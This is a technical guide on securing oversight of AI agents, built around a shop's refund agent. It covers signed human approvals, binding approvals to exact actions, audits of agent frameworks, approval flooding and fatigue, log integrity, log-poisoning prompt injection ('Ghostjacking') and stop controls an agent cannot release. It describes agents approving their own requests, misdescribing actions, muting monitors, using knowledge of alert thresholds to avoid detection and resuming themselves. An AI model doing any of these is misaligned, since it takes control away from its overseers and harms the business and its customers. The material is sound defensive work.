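An attested key proves that a genuine device holds it, but not that the device belongs to the supervisor. Breckenridge and colleagues require the service to establish that link during setup, for example by enrolling the phone in a session that began before the agent controlled the computer. A supervisor could still hand the phone to a colleague, and only a biometric check tied to the individual on every approval would prevent that.

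Kodathala and colleagues consider an attack in which a user has no passkey yet, so an agent may be able to register its own and then approve its own requests. Their system requires a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, to register a user's first passkey. Their formal analysis found that the agent could approve its own actions when they removed the assumption that only the device's holder can enrol. The shop should apply the same care to replacing a lost phone, or that will become the easiest way in. If it emailed a replacement link to the support inbox, the agent could use the link to register its own passkey.

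The service also has to change so that it issues the requests, stores the public keys and refuses any approval without a valid signature. The shop can add this to its own oversight service, but a customer of a wallet or payment company has to wait for the company to do so. To protect files on a local machine, someone first has to build a service there that is isolated from the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues leave company-wide systems and the infrastructure that AI models run on as open problems.

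### People who approve without reading

None of these protocols can make a supervisor pay attention. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly leave that problem out, and describe a signature from Countersign as evidence of approval but not of due attention. A hostile agent can exploit this by sending requests until a tired supervisor approves one.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this kind of flooding. Without limits on requests, the attack always succeeded against their moderately attentive simulated approver. When their system allowed only one pending request per session and locked the agent out after three denials, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. No people took part, so these rates depend on assumed probabilities of missing a detail and shouldn't be read as estimates for real staff. The results suggest that limits reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Using a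 second device made no difference to the problem.

NIST used to accept a login method in which people compared a number on two screens and pressed "approve", but dropped it because people similarly approved without comparing. Users must now transfer the number from one screen to the other, usually by typing it. NIST also recommends limiting how many push notifications a service sends before the next successful login.

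Typing a random number shows that the supervisor looked at the number, but they may still have ignored the amount. The bank card reader goes further by requiring the customer to enter the payment details themselves. For its rarest and most damaging actions, the shop could likewise have the supervisor type the new refund limit into the phone before it signs.

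## Tying each approval to the exact action that runs

A signature from a supervisor's phone proves that the supervisor approved something. The second half of Kodathala and colleagues' test requires the service to run exactly what the supervisor approved. An approval from the right person can still fail if it names a session but no amount, if the amount changes after the supervisor confirms, or if the supervisor read a false description that the agent wrote.

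Payment companies in Europe already have to meet a version of this requirement, known as dynamic linking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires them to show the amount and the payee to a customer who is approving a remote payment. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The company must also protect the displayed details from tampering, accept each code only once, and block further attempts after at most five failures in a row.

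An amount and a payee describe a bank transfer fairly well, but an email or a file operation has other arguments that can do harm. Kodathala and colleagues compared an approval screen that showed only the amount and payee with one that showed every argument. Attacks got past their moderately attentive simulated approver 20% of the time with the short screen and 6% with the full one, because the short screen could leave out the harmful part, such as an email's text or an extra recipient. An approval therefore has to cover the whole call, and the screen has to show all of it.

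### One $900 refund, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up, in which a gateway on a separate machine carries out every consequential call for the agent. In the shop, the oversight service would be that gateway. Suppose the refund agent asks for a $900 refund, above the $500 limit, on order 6120.

1. The service turns the call into a descriptor, a record with fixed fields. It refuses arguments it doesn't recognise, accepts at most one amount and one currency, and leaves out the agent's explanation.
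2. It writes the descriptor in a canonical format, in which the same record always produces the same text, and computes a digest of that text. A digest is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the text does.
3. It stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
4. The supervisor opens the approval page on a phone. The service's own code draws the approval card from the stored descriptor.
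5. The supervisor confirms, and a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that includes the digest.
6. The agent asks again, quoting the identifier. The service checks the signed approval, marks it as used and pays the refund in the stored descriptor.

The digest covers all of these fields:

| Field | Value for this refund |
|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` |
| Kind of effect | Payment |
| Arguments, each with a type | Order 6120; amount 900.00; currency USD; payee, the card ending 4417; reason, "arrived damaged" |
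| Targets | The card ending 4417 |
| Account, agent and session | The shop's refunds account; the refund agent; session 88 |
| Claimed origin | "Customer email", which the agent asserts and the service can't verify |
| Issue and expiry times | 10:02 and 10:32 |

If Δ is the descriptor and JCS is the canonical format, the service computes the digest h and the challenge c like this:

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

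c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))

The tag names the version of the protocol, and the nonce is a random number that makes each challenge unique. The last field stays empty unless the supervisor also agrees to similar calls in future.

If the agent changes $900 to $9,000 before the supervisor sees the request, the card shows $9,000. If it sends $9,000 after the supervisor has signed, the digests no longer match and the service pays nothing. If it sends only the identifier, the service pays the $900 in its stored copy. A second attempt with the same identifier fails because the approval has already been used. The supervisor can't change the amount either, so a supervisor who thinks $600 would be fairer has to deny the request and wait for a new one.

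Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with an automated proof tool, which confirmed that only the approved action runs, and only once, however many sessions the agent opens. The proof that only the approved action runs assumes that the service's page shows the supervisor the matching refund, because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. It also assumes that the supervisor decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation. The tool found an attack each time the researchers dropped one of these assumptions. Countersign depends less on a web page because its phone app displays the same text that it signs.

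Binding also has no effect on calls that never need approval. Two $450 refunds on order 6120 would each fall under the shop's limit. In the researchers' tests, splitting a payment into small pieces always worked when the policy had no limit on the total and never worked when it had one. Step-Up's default policy requires a fresh approval once a user's actions within ten minutes number five or total $200. The shop could instead add up the refunds for each order, since refunds on a busy day would soon exceed a limit on all orders combined.

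### Approved actions that change or run twice

Jing found both faults in a working system, the four-role design for a Windows computer. Its first version checked that the request hadn't changed since it was approved, but didn't check the file the request would run. So if someone changed the file after approval, the executor would run the new contents.

With the fix, the executor recomputed a digest of the file's exact bytes just before running it. Across 31 attempts to tamper with an approved action or its approval, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. The two versions differed only in this check, so the improvement is good evidence that the check works. In a separate test with real files, before the fix, two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy file, and after it none of the seven ran.

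An early version also let agents reuse some approvals. It blocked 77.8% of reused approvals, and making each approval valid only once raised that to 100%. The executor now records each use itself. If a separate step were responsible for recording it and failed unnoticed, the approval would stay valid.

Design review had caught neither fault. The reusable approval looked like an ordinary pass in the results until Jing presented a used one again.

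The shop could make the file mistake with a refund that involves no files. Suppose the supervisor approves "refund order 6120 in full" and the payment code looks up the order total afterwards. If the total has changed since the approval, the service pays an amount the supervisor didn't approve. The descriptor has to include the amount, and the payment code has to use that copy.

### What agent frameworks do by default

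Many builders use the pause built into their agent framework (the library that runs the model and its tools) instead of writing their own approval step. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and could measure binding, meaning whether an approval is tied to the exact action that runs, in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed.

| Mechanism | Is the approved action the one that runs? |
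|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes. It rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Yes. It runs exactly the code that the person approved |
| MCP Python kit | Yes. The arguments stay on the server |
| Google ADK | In part. Anyone who can write to the stored session can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | No. It runs the arguments in the saved state when the run resumes |
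| Agno | No. It has the same fault as LangGraph |
| Pydantic AI | No. It runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, hook before a tool call | No, though the gap is minor. A later hook can change the arguments |

In LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI, an approval is only a signal to continue, and the framework then looks up which call to run. A builder can fix this by storing the approved call in a separate service and comparing the resumed call with it.

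Five mechanisms mark an approval as used only within the current run, so the approval works again if someone restores the run to an earlier saved state. The researchers could test flooding with approval requests in seven cases, and none limited the number of requests. In the five frameworks with a built-in pause, the model could raise 20 requests in a single turn. By the researchers' reading, no framework produces a signed record that an outsider could check.

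A pass in the table also doesn't mean an approval is independent of the agent. In these frameworks, the code that receives the approval usually runs in the agent's own process, where the agent can reach it.

These results cover the frameworks' default mechanisms in the versions available in autumn 2026. Careful builders can close several of the gaps, and new releases may close others, though upgrading does not guarantee a fix. An earlier report listed Agno as vulnerable up to version 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues found the same fault in 3.1.3.

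### Elicitation and Microsoft's action-bound design

The MCP kit passed the binding test because the agent's host never holds the arguments while a person answers. But in tests of form-mode elicitation, Kodathala and colleagues found that the kit forwards whatever question text the server writes to the client unaltered, including invisible characters and imitations of trusted labels. A payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different account produced identical questions, and both went through after the client returned `accept`.

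The protocol already directs sensitive requests to URL mode, so these results matter mainly to builders who use forms for approvals anyway. The shop's oversight service writes its own questions, so the shop can fix this itself. The service should generate each question from the stored refund and make hidden characters visible in any text that came from a customer's email.

The approval design in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, specified in ADR 0030, was the strongest outside design the researchers tested. Its digest covers the whole action, so the toolkit refused an action that changed after approval. Each approval works once, and the toolkit won't accept a language model's output where the rules require a person.

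The tests also showed some limits. The toolkit formats decimal numbers the way Python does, so a checker written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. The mismatch could block a legitimate refund but couldn't release a wrong one. The toolkit also let the researchers open 50 pending requests, because its design leaves rate limits to the surrounding application. The approver doesn't sign the action, so an accountant would have to trust the toolkit's own log.

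Even when an approval is tied to the exact action, its display can mislead the person approving it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every binding attack that Kodathala and colleagues ran against it. But its sample approval card shows a name the merchant chose, while the approval covers the merchant's ID, so two merchants can look the same to the person approving.

### A card the agent can't write

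Binding doesn't protect a supervisor who approves a refund that the agent misdescribed, because the wrong refund still goes through exactly as requested. The Step-Up card guards against this by taking its values from the descriptor. The card's title lists every recipient, and the card flags hidden characters and first-time recipients. Argument names that the agent chose appear in their own section, so that the supervisor doesn't mistake them for the service's labels. The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

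To test the card, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, with an agent that claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested something else. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver had only the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the approver compared the trusted card with the task. The remaining successes were all actions that the policy allowed without approval.

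This approver checks the entire card every time, which no supervisor will do, so 3% is a best case. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. The card made no difference for that approver, and attacks succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. A shop that wants to be safe should leave the agent's explanation off the card. Supervisors lose some context without it, but they can open the customer's email themselves.

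The researchers also had 15 language models from nine vendors act as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. One harmful request was to send a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved it when they read the description, which omitted the blind copy, and refused it when they read the card.

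The gain comes mostly from the information the card adds. For several kinds of attack, the description contained nothing a reader could have caught, so the low figure is weak evidence of the models' judgement. With the card, the models did worst on plausible substitutes, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and refused 88% of them.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while the description led to no refusals. Most of these refusals were caused by the test itself, since 88 of the 103 cited placeholders used instead of real message text. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. Anthropic reports that the model that reviews actions in Claude Code, which never sees the agent's explanation, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. Most of those actions were routine, though, whereas the 11 harmless requests were meant to be difficult.

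If the shop lets a supervising agent deny refunds, it should show that agent the card but not the refund agent's account of events. An honest customer could lose a refund because someone forgot to fill in a template field.

### How people judge what they see

No people took part in any of these tests, so the 3% and 98% can't predict how supervisors will do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four approval screens.

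| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Seeing the exact arguments helped, but people who saw them still approved more than two in five harmful requests. Many of these requests were harmful only because of something earlier in the task. In one, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send it to the auditor. The tool and recipient were acceptable, and the file's name looked ordinary.

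The refund queue has the same weakness. If the agent has already sent the customer a replacement, the supervisor has no reason to refuse an approval card that correctly shows "$900, order 6120, card ending 4417". The service could add a line from the order system, not from the agent, such as "A replacement for this order shipped on Tuesday".

Hossain and colleagues tested a line of this kind in their fourth screen. It did better than the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The line also depends on a monitor detecting the earlier step. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a supervisor would see no warning about the rest.

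### Fatigue and floods

People refuse fewer dangerous requests as they see more prompts, as the paid testers in the Claude Code experiment did. Many users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. 62% of users had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

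*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A compromised agent can also tire reviewers on purpose by flooding them with requests. Step-Up limits each session to one pending card and six calls a minute, allows each user at most three pending cards, merges identical requests, and locks the agent out after three denials. Floods still succeeded about half the time in the simulation, because each request that reaches a person is another chance for that person to miss something. The shop should therefore treat a lockout as an incident. If a supervisor has denied three refunds in a session, somebody should find out why before the agent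 can request a fourth.

Asking about fewer actions can reduce fatigue, but attacks can then use the actions that no longer need approval. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this tradeoff, assuming that each prompt makes a careless approval more likely later in the session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the approver saw every action, 62% when the approver saw none, and 31% when prompts covered only amounts and new payees. In that last case, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. Different assumptions about fatigue changed which policy came out best, so the shop can't use these figures to set its limit. They do suggest checking what a looser policy would let through before counting the reduction in prompts as a benefit.

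### Standing permissions

An approver who keeps seeing similar requests will want to approve future ones in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that every method agent products use to reduce approval prompts either widens what the product trusts or relies on a correctly configured sandbox. Such a standing permission widens what the product trusts, so its scope matters more than the number of prompts it saves.

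Payment law also offers a precedent. Under the European Commission's rules, customers can list trusted payees and pay them without the full check, but creating or changing the list requires the check. Regular payments don't need it after the first payment if the amount and payee stay the same. Remote payments of up to €30 don't need it while the customer's unchecked payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

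Step-Up's "allow similar" option is stricter in most respects. The service, not the agent, writes the permission from the call the supervisor has just approved, and the supervisor's signature covers it. Every argument stays fixed except the amount, which gets a cap, and free text, which gets a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. The permission applies to one tool in one session, expires, and has limits on the number of uses and the total amount. But one careless tick also approves the later uses, which is why the option backfired with the careless simulated approver.

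This option is almost useless for the refund queue. The payee can't vary, so ticking "allow similar" on the $900 refund would permit only more refunds to the same customer, and those are the refunds a supervisor should check most closely. The option suits repeated actions with one recipient, such as sending a daily report to the warehouse.

The shop could let supervisors write general rules instead, but some evidence suggests that people decide little through such rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending,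 deleting and reading private information.

The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked, its members approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. Overall, the second group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group without rules. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in the second group did so automatically under an "allow" rule. People had approved the other 133 at the time.

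Yan's study doesn't establish why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already been careful. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, because nearly everyone in both groups was happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

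For the shop, a rule that requires the agent to ask leaves the work with the supervisor and may make the answers more lenient. A rule that settles cases, such as automatic refunds up to $800 once the warehouse has scanned the goods, shortens the queue. Because it also applies to every later refund that fits it, the owner should approve its exact text, including an expiry date, on a trusted device.

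## Keeping monitors and logs out of the agent's hands

A refund that goes through automatically under a standing rule never reaches a supervisor. If something is wrong with it, the shop can find out only from its monitor or its log, so the refund agent must not be able to disable the monitor or alter the log. Monitoring records also contain text that outsiders wrote, and an agent that reads the records may follow that text as an instruction.

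### What the refund agent needs from a monitor

The shop's inventory showed that the agent had access to `mute_alert`. Commercial monitoring services offer many more functions, and some with harmless-sounding names can have the same effect as muting. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, provides tools that set what share of a service's traces it keeps (a trace records one request's path through the software). Datadog warns that a low setting can drop most traces. An alert that depends on the dropped traces may then never fire.

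For each function, the shop has to decide whether the agent's work requires it.

| What a caller can do | Does the refund agent need it? | The shop's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read events | Yes, to find out whether its own refunds went through | Read-only access to its own events |
| Read the alert rules | No | Staff only |
| Change a threshold | No | Staff, with approval on a trusted device |
| Mute an alert | No | Staff, for a limited time |
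| Close an incident | No, though it may know that the cause has gone | The agent can add a note, and staff close the incident |
| Change which events the monitor keeps | No | Staff, with approval on a trusted device |
| Delete or rewrite records | No | Nobody; records expire on a fixed schedule |
| Raise an alert | Yes, if it notices something odd | Allowed, up to a fixed number per hour |

The limit on raising alerts is there because a flood of false ones can hide a real one.

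### What three vendors' MCP servers allow

PagerDuty makes software that alerts on-call staff. PagerDuty's *Tools Overview* lists 55 tools for its MCP server, 37 of which only read. The other 18 are off by default and become available when someone starts the server with the flag `--enable-write-tools`. One of them, `manage_incidents`, changes an incident's status, priority or assignees, and others change the on-call schedule or the rules that route events. Assigning an incident to someone on holiday can silence it about as well as closing it. A team that only wants its agent to add notes to incidents has to set the same flag, so it should filter out the other 17 write tools, in line with the advice in PagerDuty's *Write Tools*.

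Grafana, a dashboard and alerting tool, instead allows writes unless an administrator chooses read-only mode with `--disable-write`, according to Grafana's *Enable and disable tools*. The administrator can then turn individual write tools back on. Grafana's example allows changes to alert rules while keeping silences disabled. But anyone who can edit an alert rule may be able to raise its threshold so high that the alert never fires.

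Read-only mode in newer versions of Grafana also removes two query tools. These tools pass queries to the database unfiltered, so they can write to it if the database credentials allow it. If the shop kept its refund log in such a database, either query tool could change the log.

Datadog's default set of tools includes `execute_code_write`, which runs JavaScript written by the agent to create, update or delete supported resources. In one of Datadog's sample prompts, a user asks the agent to find monitors that haven't notified anyone in 90 days and mute the ones the user approves. The caller needs a general write permission and one for the resource, but the server adds no confirmation step and relies on the host's. A reviewer who searches the tool list for names containing "mute" would miss this tool.

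Datadog also has tools for editing and deleting guardrails, the rules for which repairs its agent, Bits, may make and who must approve them. These tools require the argument `confirm: true`, and Datadog's documentation tells users that their own agent should check with them before setting it. But the agent can set the argument without checking, so its presence is not evidence that a person agreed.

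Datadog's `create_datadog_monitor` tool has a better design. It creates only a draft, which sends no notifications until someone publishes it in Datadog's own interface. The shop could let its agent propose a new alert in the same way.

Builders also need to check where each restriction is stored. PagerDuty's sample configuration puts both the write flag and the user's API key in the host's settings. With Datadog, the choice of toolsets is part of the address the client connects to. An agent that can edit its host's settings could undo either restriction. A read-only flag also doesn't limit a key that the agent can use elsewhere.

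Permissions enforced by the vendor are safer. Datadog checks the caller's permission on every tool call and rejects writes from read-only users. Administrators can turn off write tools for the whole organisation or restrict what each AI client may do. In Microsoft's instructions for connecting an agent to Datadog, a key needs the write scope only if the agent has to create or modify something. But the server forwards the caller's credentials, so an agent connected under an administrator's login gets the administrator's power to mute. The shop should give the agent its own service account with read permission only.

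### Who writes the record

The enforcement point should write the log because it handles every call, whereas an agent that reports its own actions can leave some out, by mistake or deliberately. In Jing's four-role system, the software around the agent records each decision, execution, receipt and close-out. It only adds lines to the log file, which is outside the area the agent can write to. Datadog likewise records every call to its MCP server, with the tool's name, the arguments, the user and the client. The server never receives the prompt or the model's reasoning, so an investigator can't tell from the log why the agent made a call.

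If the oversight service does the recording, the refund agent doesn't need access to the log. If the shop wants the agent to leave notes, the service can accept the text, add the time and the agent's identity itself, and append the result. The service should have no function for editing or deleting entries. Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue, Protection of Audit Information, includes protection against unauthorised modification and deletion.

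The service should write one log entry before it pays and another with the outcome, and it should refuse to pay if it can't write the first. Builders have to test that refusal. Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, for example by making the log unwritable, and the system refused to act in 87.5% of these tests.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Someone with enough access can still change a log that the agent can't reach. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including in each entry a digest of the one before. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and dᵢ is its digest, then:

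dᵢ = SHA-256(dᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the service joins the two pieces before computing the digest. Real SHA-256 digests have 64 characters, and the four-character ones below are invented.

| Entry | Text | Previous digest | This entry's digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, refund agent requests $740, held as item 31 | `0000` | `8c1f` |
| 2 | 09:40, supervisor denies item 31 | `8c1f` | `3ad7` |
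| 3 | 09:52, refund agent calls `mute_alert`, refused | `3ad7` | `e27b` |

Suppose somebody changes "denies" to "approves" in entry 2.

1. An auditor recomputes the digest of entry 2 and gets `91c0`, which doesn't match the stored `3ad7`.
2. If the editor has also replaced the stored digest with `91c0`, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still gives `3ad7` as the previous digest.
3. If the editor has recomputed entry 3 as well, the whole chain is consistent again, but it now ends in `5f2e` instead of `e27b`.

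The auditor can detect the third version only with a copy of `e27b` kept somewhere the editor couldn't write to. The shop could send the latest digest to its accountant every hour. Anyone who controls the log could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries undetected. The shop should also send the number of entries, which makes it easy to see when somebody has cut entries off the end.

Jing applied the same idea to the rules by storing digests of the gate's code and the policy file where the agent cannot write. An auditor can then detect changes to the rules as well as to the records.

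### Records that never arrive

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach the log. When several processes wrote to Jing's log at once, some records disappeared without any error.

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 torn lines, or broken records the software couldn't read. No attacker was involved, and the agent had no access to the file. The same design had recorded every action in the main benchmark, where actions ran one after another, so it would have passed an ordinary test.

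Jing fixed the problem with a lock, which makes processes write one at a time, and an instruction to the operating system to put each record on disk before continuing. No records went missing after that in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers. Each write took about 4.5 times as long. That delay hardly matters for a refund that may wait hours for a supervisor, but it might matter for a busy coding agent.

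A log can therefore be incomplete even when it is out of the agent's reach. The chain in the shop's log wouldn't reveal the gap, because entries that were never stored leave no broken link. Chaining also needs the lock, because if two processes read the same last digest and both add an entry, the chain splits and an auditor sees what looks like tampering.

The shop should compare its log with a record it doesn't write, such as the payment company's statement. A refund in the statement with no matching log entry means the log lost a record or somebody bypassed the service. Jing's software also skipped unreadable lines silently, so a separate check has to count them.

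An executor that looks up each approval in the log to check that it is valid and unused has more to search as the log grows. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two. At that length, finding a fresh approval took 164 milliseconds. Reading the file from the end cut this to under one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. Jing warns that an attacker could slow the system down by forcing many such searches.

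### Instructions inside the log

Agents also read logs, and text planted in a log can manipulate them. The security startup Tenet demonstrated this on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. An agent reviewing a firewall's log followed text an outsider had planted there, redirected the company's domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, although the firewall had blocked every request involved. The design fault was letting the same agent read text from outsiders and change the company's settings.

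The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model, and Tenet sells protection against rogue agents. The number of companies exposed is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures are for the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

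Tenet argues that monitoring platforms can't close this gap at their end. It recommends blocking agents' outbound network access by default, requiring a person to approve every command, and never letting agents run instructions found in the data they read. Blocking network access limits theft but wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it already has. Approving every command tires reviewers, and no model reliably ignores instructions in the data it reads.

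The dependable part of the remedy is to take powers away from any agent that reads the log. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown lists firewall logs, error trackers, fraud alerts and support tickets among the records that outsiders can influence, and advises limiting what an agent may do with anything it reads there. Datadog warns that some of its tools return text that an agent might treat as instructions, and tells customers to grant only the permissions their work needs.

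An AI monitor can be misled in the same way. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster presented at the same conference, Salesforce researcher Seymour warns that planted text can lead security agents to suppress detections or investigate decoys. At the shop, such text can silence an alert without anyone calling `mute_alert`. A refund's "reason" field contains words from the customer or the refund agent, and a monitor that reads "finance has already cleared this" there may not report the refund.

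The shop should therefore trigger its important alerts with fixed rules that use only fields the service filled in, such as the amount and the payee. An AI monitor can read the free text and raise further alerts, but it shouldn't be able to cancel one.

If the shop's monitor summarises an alert for other agents, the summary should still mark which words came from a customer. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, an AI built into the error tracker Sentry adopted an attacker's false fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent then trusted it.

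Cloudflare (2026) describes a more careful use of agents in its own managed security service. Ordinary code collects the evidence for each alert, and agents analyse it and make recommendations to human analysts. Text planted in the evidence could still distort the agents' analysis, but an analyst would have to accept a bad recommendation before it did damage.

### How much of the monitor to show the agent

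Agents with access to monitoring data can find faults much faster than a person could. One of Datadog's sample tasks is to compare error logs, response times and recent software releases to find which release caused a rise in errors. In a simpler case, if the refund agent can see that the payment company is down, it can tell the customer to expect a delay instead of repeatedly requesting the same refund.

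But the same access may show the agent how the organization monitors it. Datadog's default tools include a search that returns monitors' thresholds and alert conditions. An optional tool, `get_monitor_coverage`, lists the signals that no monitor covers. Engineers need that list to fill the gaps, but an agent that pursues its task past a known limit could use it to find actions that would go unnoticed.

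Secrecy matters much less for limits that the service enforces. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing its design. As long as the service adds up the refunds on each order, it can enforce the $500 limit whatever the agent knows, so the shop can tell the agent about the limit. The agent can then warn customers that a larger refund will take longer. But an alert that fires after six refunds to one address in an hour blocks nothing, and an agent that knows the number can stop at five. The shop should turn such alerts into enforced limits where it can, and keep the remaining alert rules from the agent.

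The agent should also see only its own events. Records from other sessions contain other customers' words, which could include text planted to manipulate the agent. Datadog lets administrators restrict a role to the logs that match a query, so a company using it could limit the agent's account to logs from its own sessions and withhold the separate permission to read monitors.

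## Building a stop control that the agent cannot release

When a monitor shows that the refund agent is misbehaving, somebody has to halt it and keep it halted. At the shop, the agent could cancel the stop itself by calling `resume`. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark for AI kill switches, takes its definition from industrial control, where the ability to halt a process is "a property of the deployment environment rather than of the process itself". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law should govern interruptions of AI agents, concludes that a stop must use controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around.

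### Many may stop, few may resume

Emergency stop buttons on factory machines work this way. iTeh's *Safety of machinery* summarises the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for these buttons. One human action must be enough to stop the machine at any time. The stop then holds until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. IDEC's *Intended resetting* quotes a further rule that people must reset the stop at the device itself, for example by unlatching the button. An earlier edition of the standard already showed resetting and restarting as separate steps (ISO, 1996).

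Stopping an agent and restarting it need different permissions because a mistaken restart lets the harm continue, while a mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. The shop can therefore let many parties stop the refund agent but very few restart it.

| Who | May stop | May resume |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Itself only | Nobody |
| Supervising agent | The refund agent | Nobody |
| The monitor's fixed rules | The refund agent | Nobody |
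| Any member of staff | Any agent | Nobody |
| The owner or a named supervisor | Any agent | Any agent, with approval on a trusted device |

The shop should also split `resume` into two functions. The first lifts the stop but leaves the agent idle, and the second starts the agent. Between the two calls, the supervisor can check what the agent did and whether the cause of the stop is gone.

A stop has to survive a reboot, so the oversight service should save it to disk and refuse all refunds if it can't read the saved record. The stop should also apply to the agent's identity and to any copy of the agent, because a stop tied to one session ends when somebody opens another. The 1996 edition of ISO's emergency stop standard requires the stop to override every other function without impairing certain other protections. Similarly, the shop's stop should leave the monitor and the log running.

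### When an email can stop the agent

If the refund agent can stop itself, a customer may be able to trigger the stop by email. *The Law of Stop* cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. The shutdown was the least harmful of the three, because the owner could have reversed it. A stop function should therefore do nothing permanent. It should keep the agent's files, hold its pending requests and leave all permissions unchanged.

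The shop can accept the risk of a false stop. Complaints would wait until a supervisor restarted the agent, and staff could answer the urgent ones by hand. If someone sent an email that caused a false stop every morning, the shop could take `stop` away from the agent and rely on staff and the monitor's rules to stop it.

A false stop does more damage when the agent's work prevents harm. An agent that blocks fraudulent card payments, for example, protects customers only while it runs. Its builder should limit who can stop it and decide in advance what takes over, such as a fixed rule that holds every large payment. Builders should also be careful about giving an agent the power to stop other agents, since one email containing injected instructions could then halt the whole business.

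### Five ways to stop an agent

| Method | What the agent could still affect | Actions under way | Agents it has started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to stop | Everything, including whether it complies | Continue unless the agent cancels them | Continue unless the agent passes on the request |
| End its process | A restart, if it can schedule one or write to the host's settings | Requests already sent may finish | Continue if they run separately |
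| Block it at the enforcement point | Anything it can do without passing that point | Calls already forwarded may finish; held calls don't run | Stop if the block covers them and their calls pass the same point |
| Revoke its credentials | Anything it can do with other credentials, or new ones it obtains | Requests already accepted may finish | Continue if they have their own credentials |
| Cut its network | Files and programs on its own machine | Requests already sent may finish, but the reply is lost | Continue if they run on other machines |

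Asking the agent to stop is the only method that lets it clean up half-finished work, but the request is only text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it. Asking can be a first step when nothing urgent is at stake.

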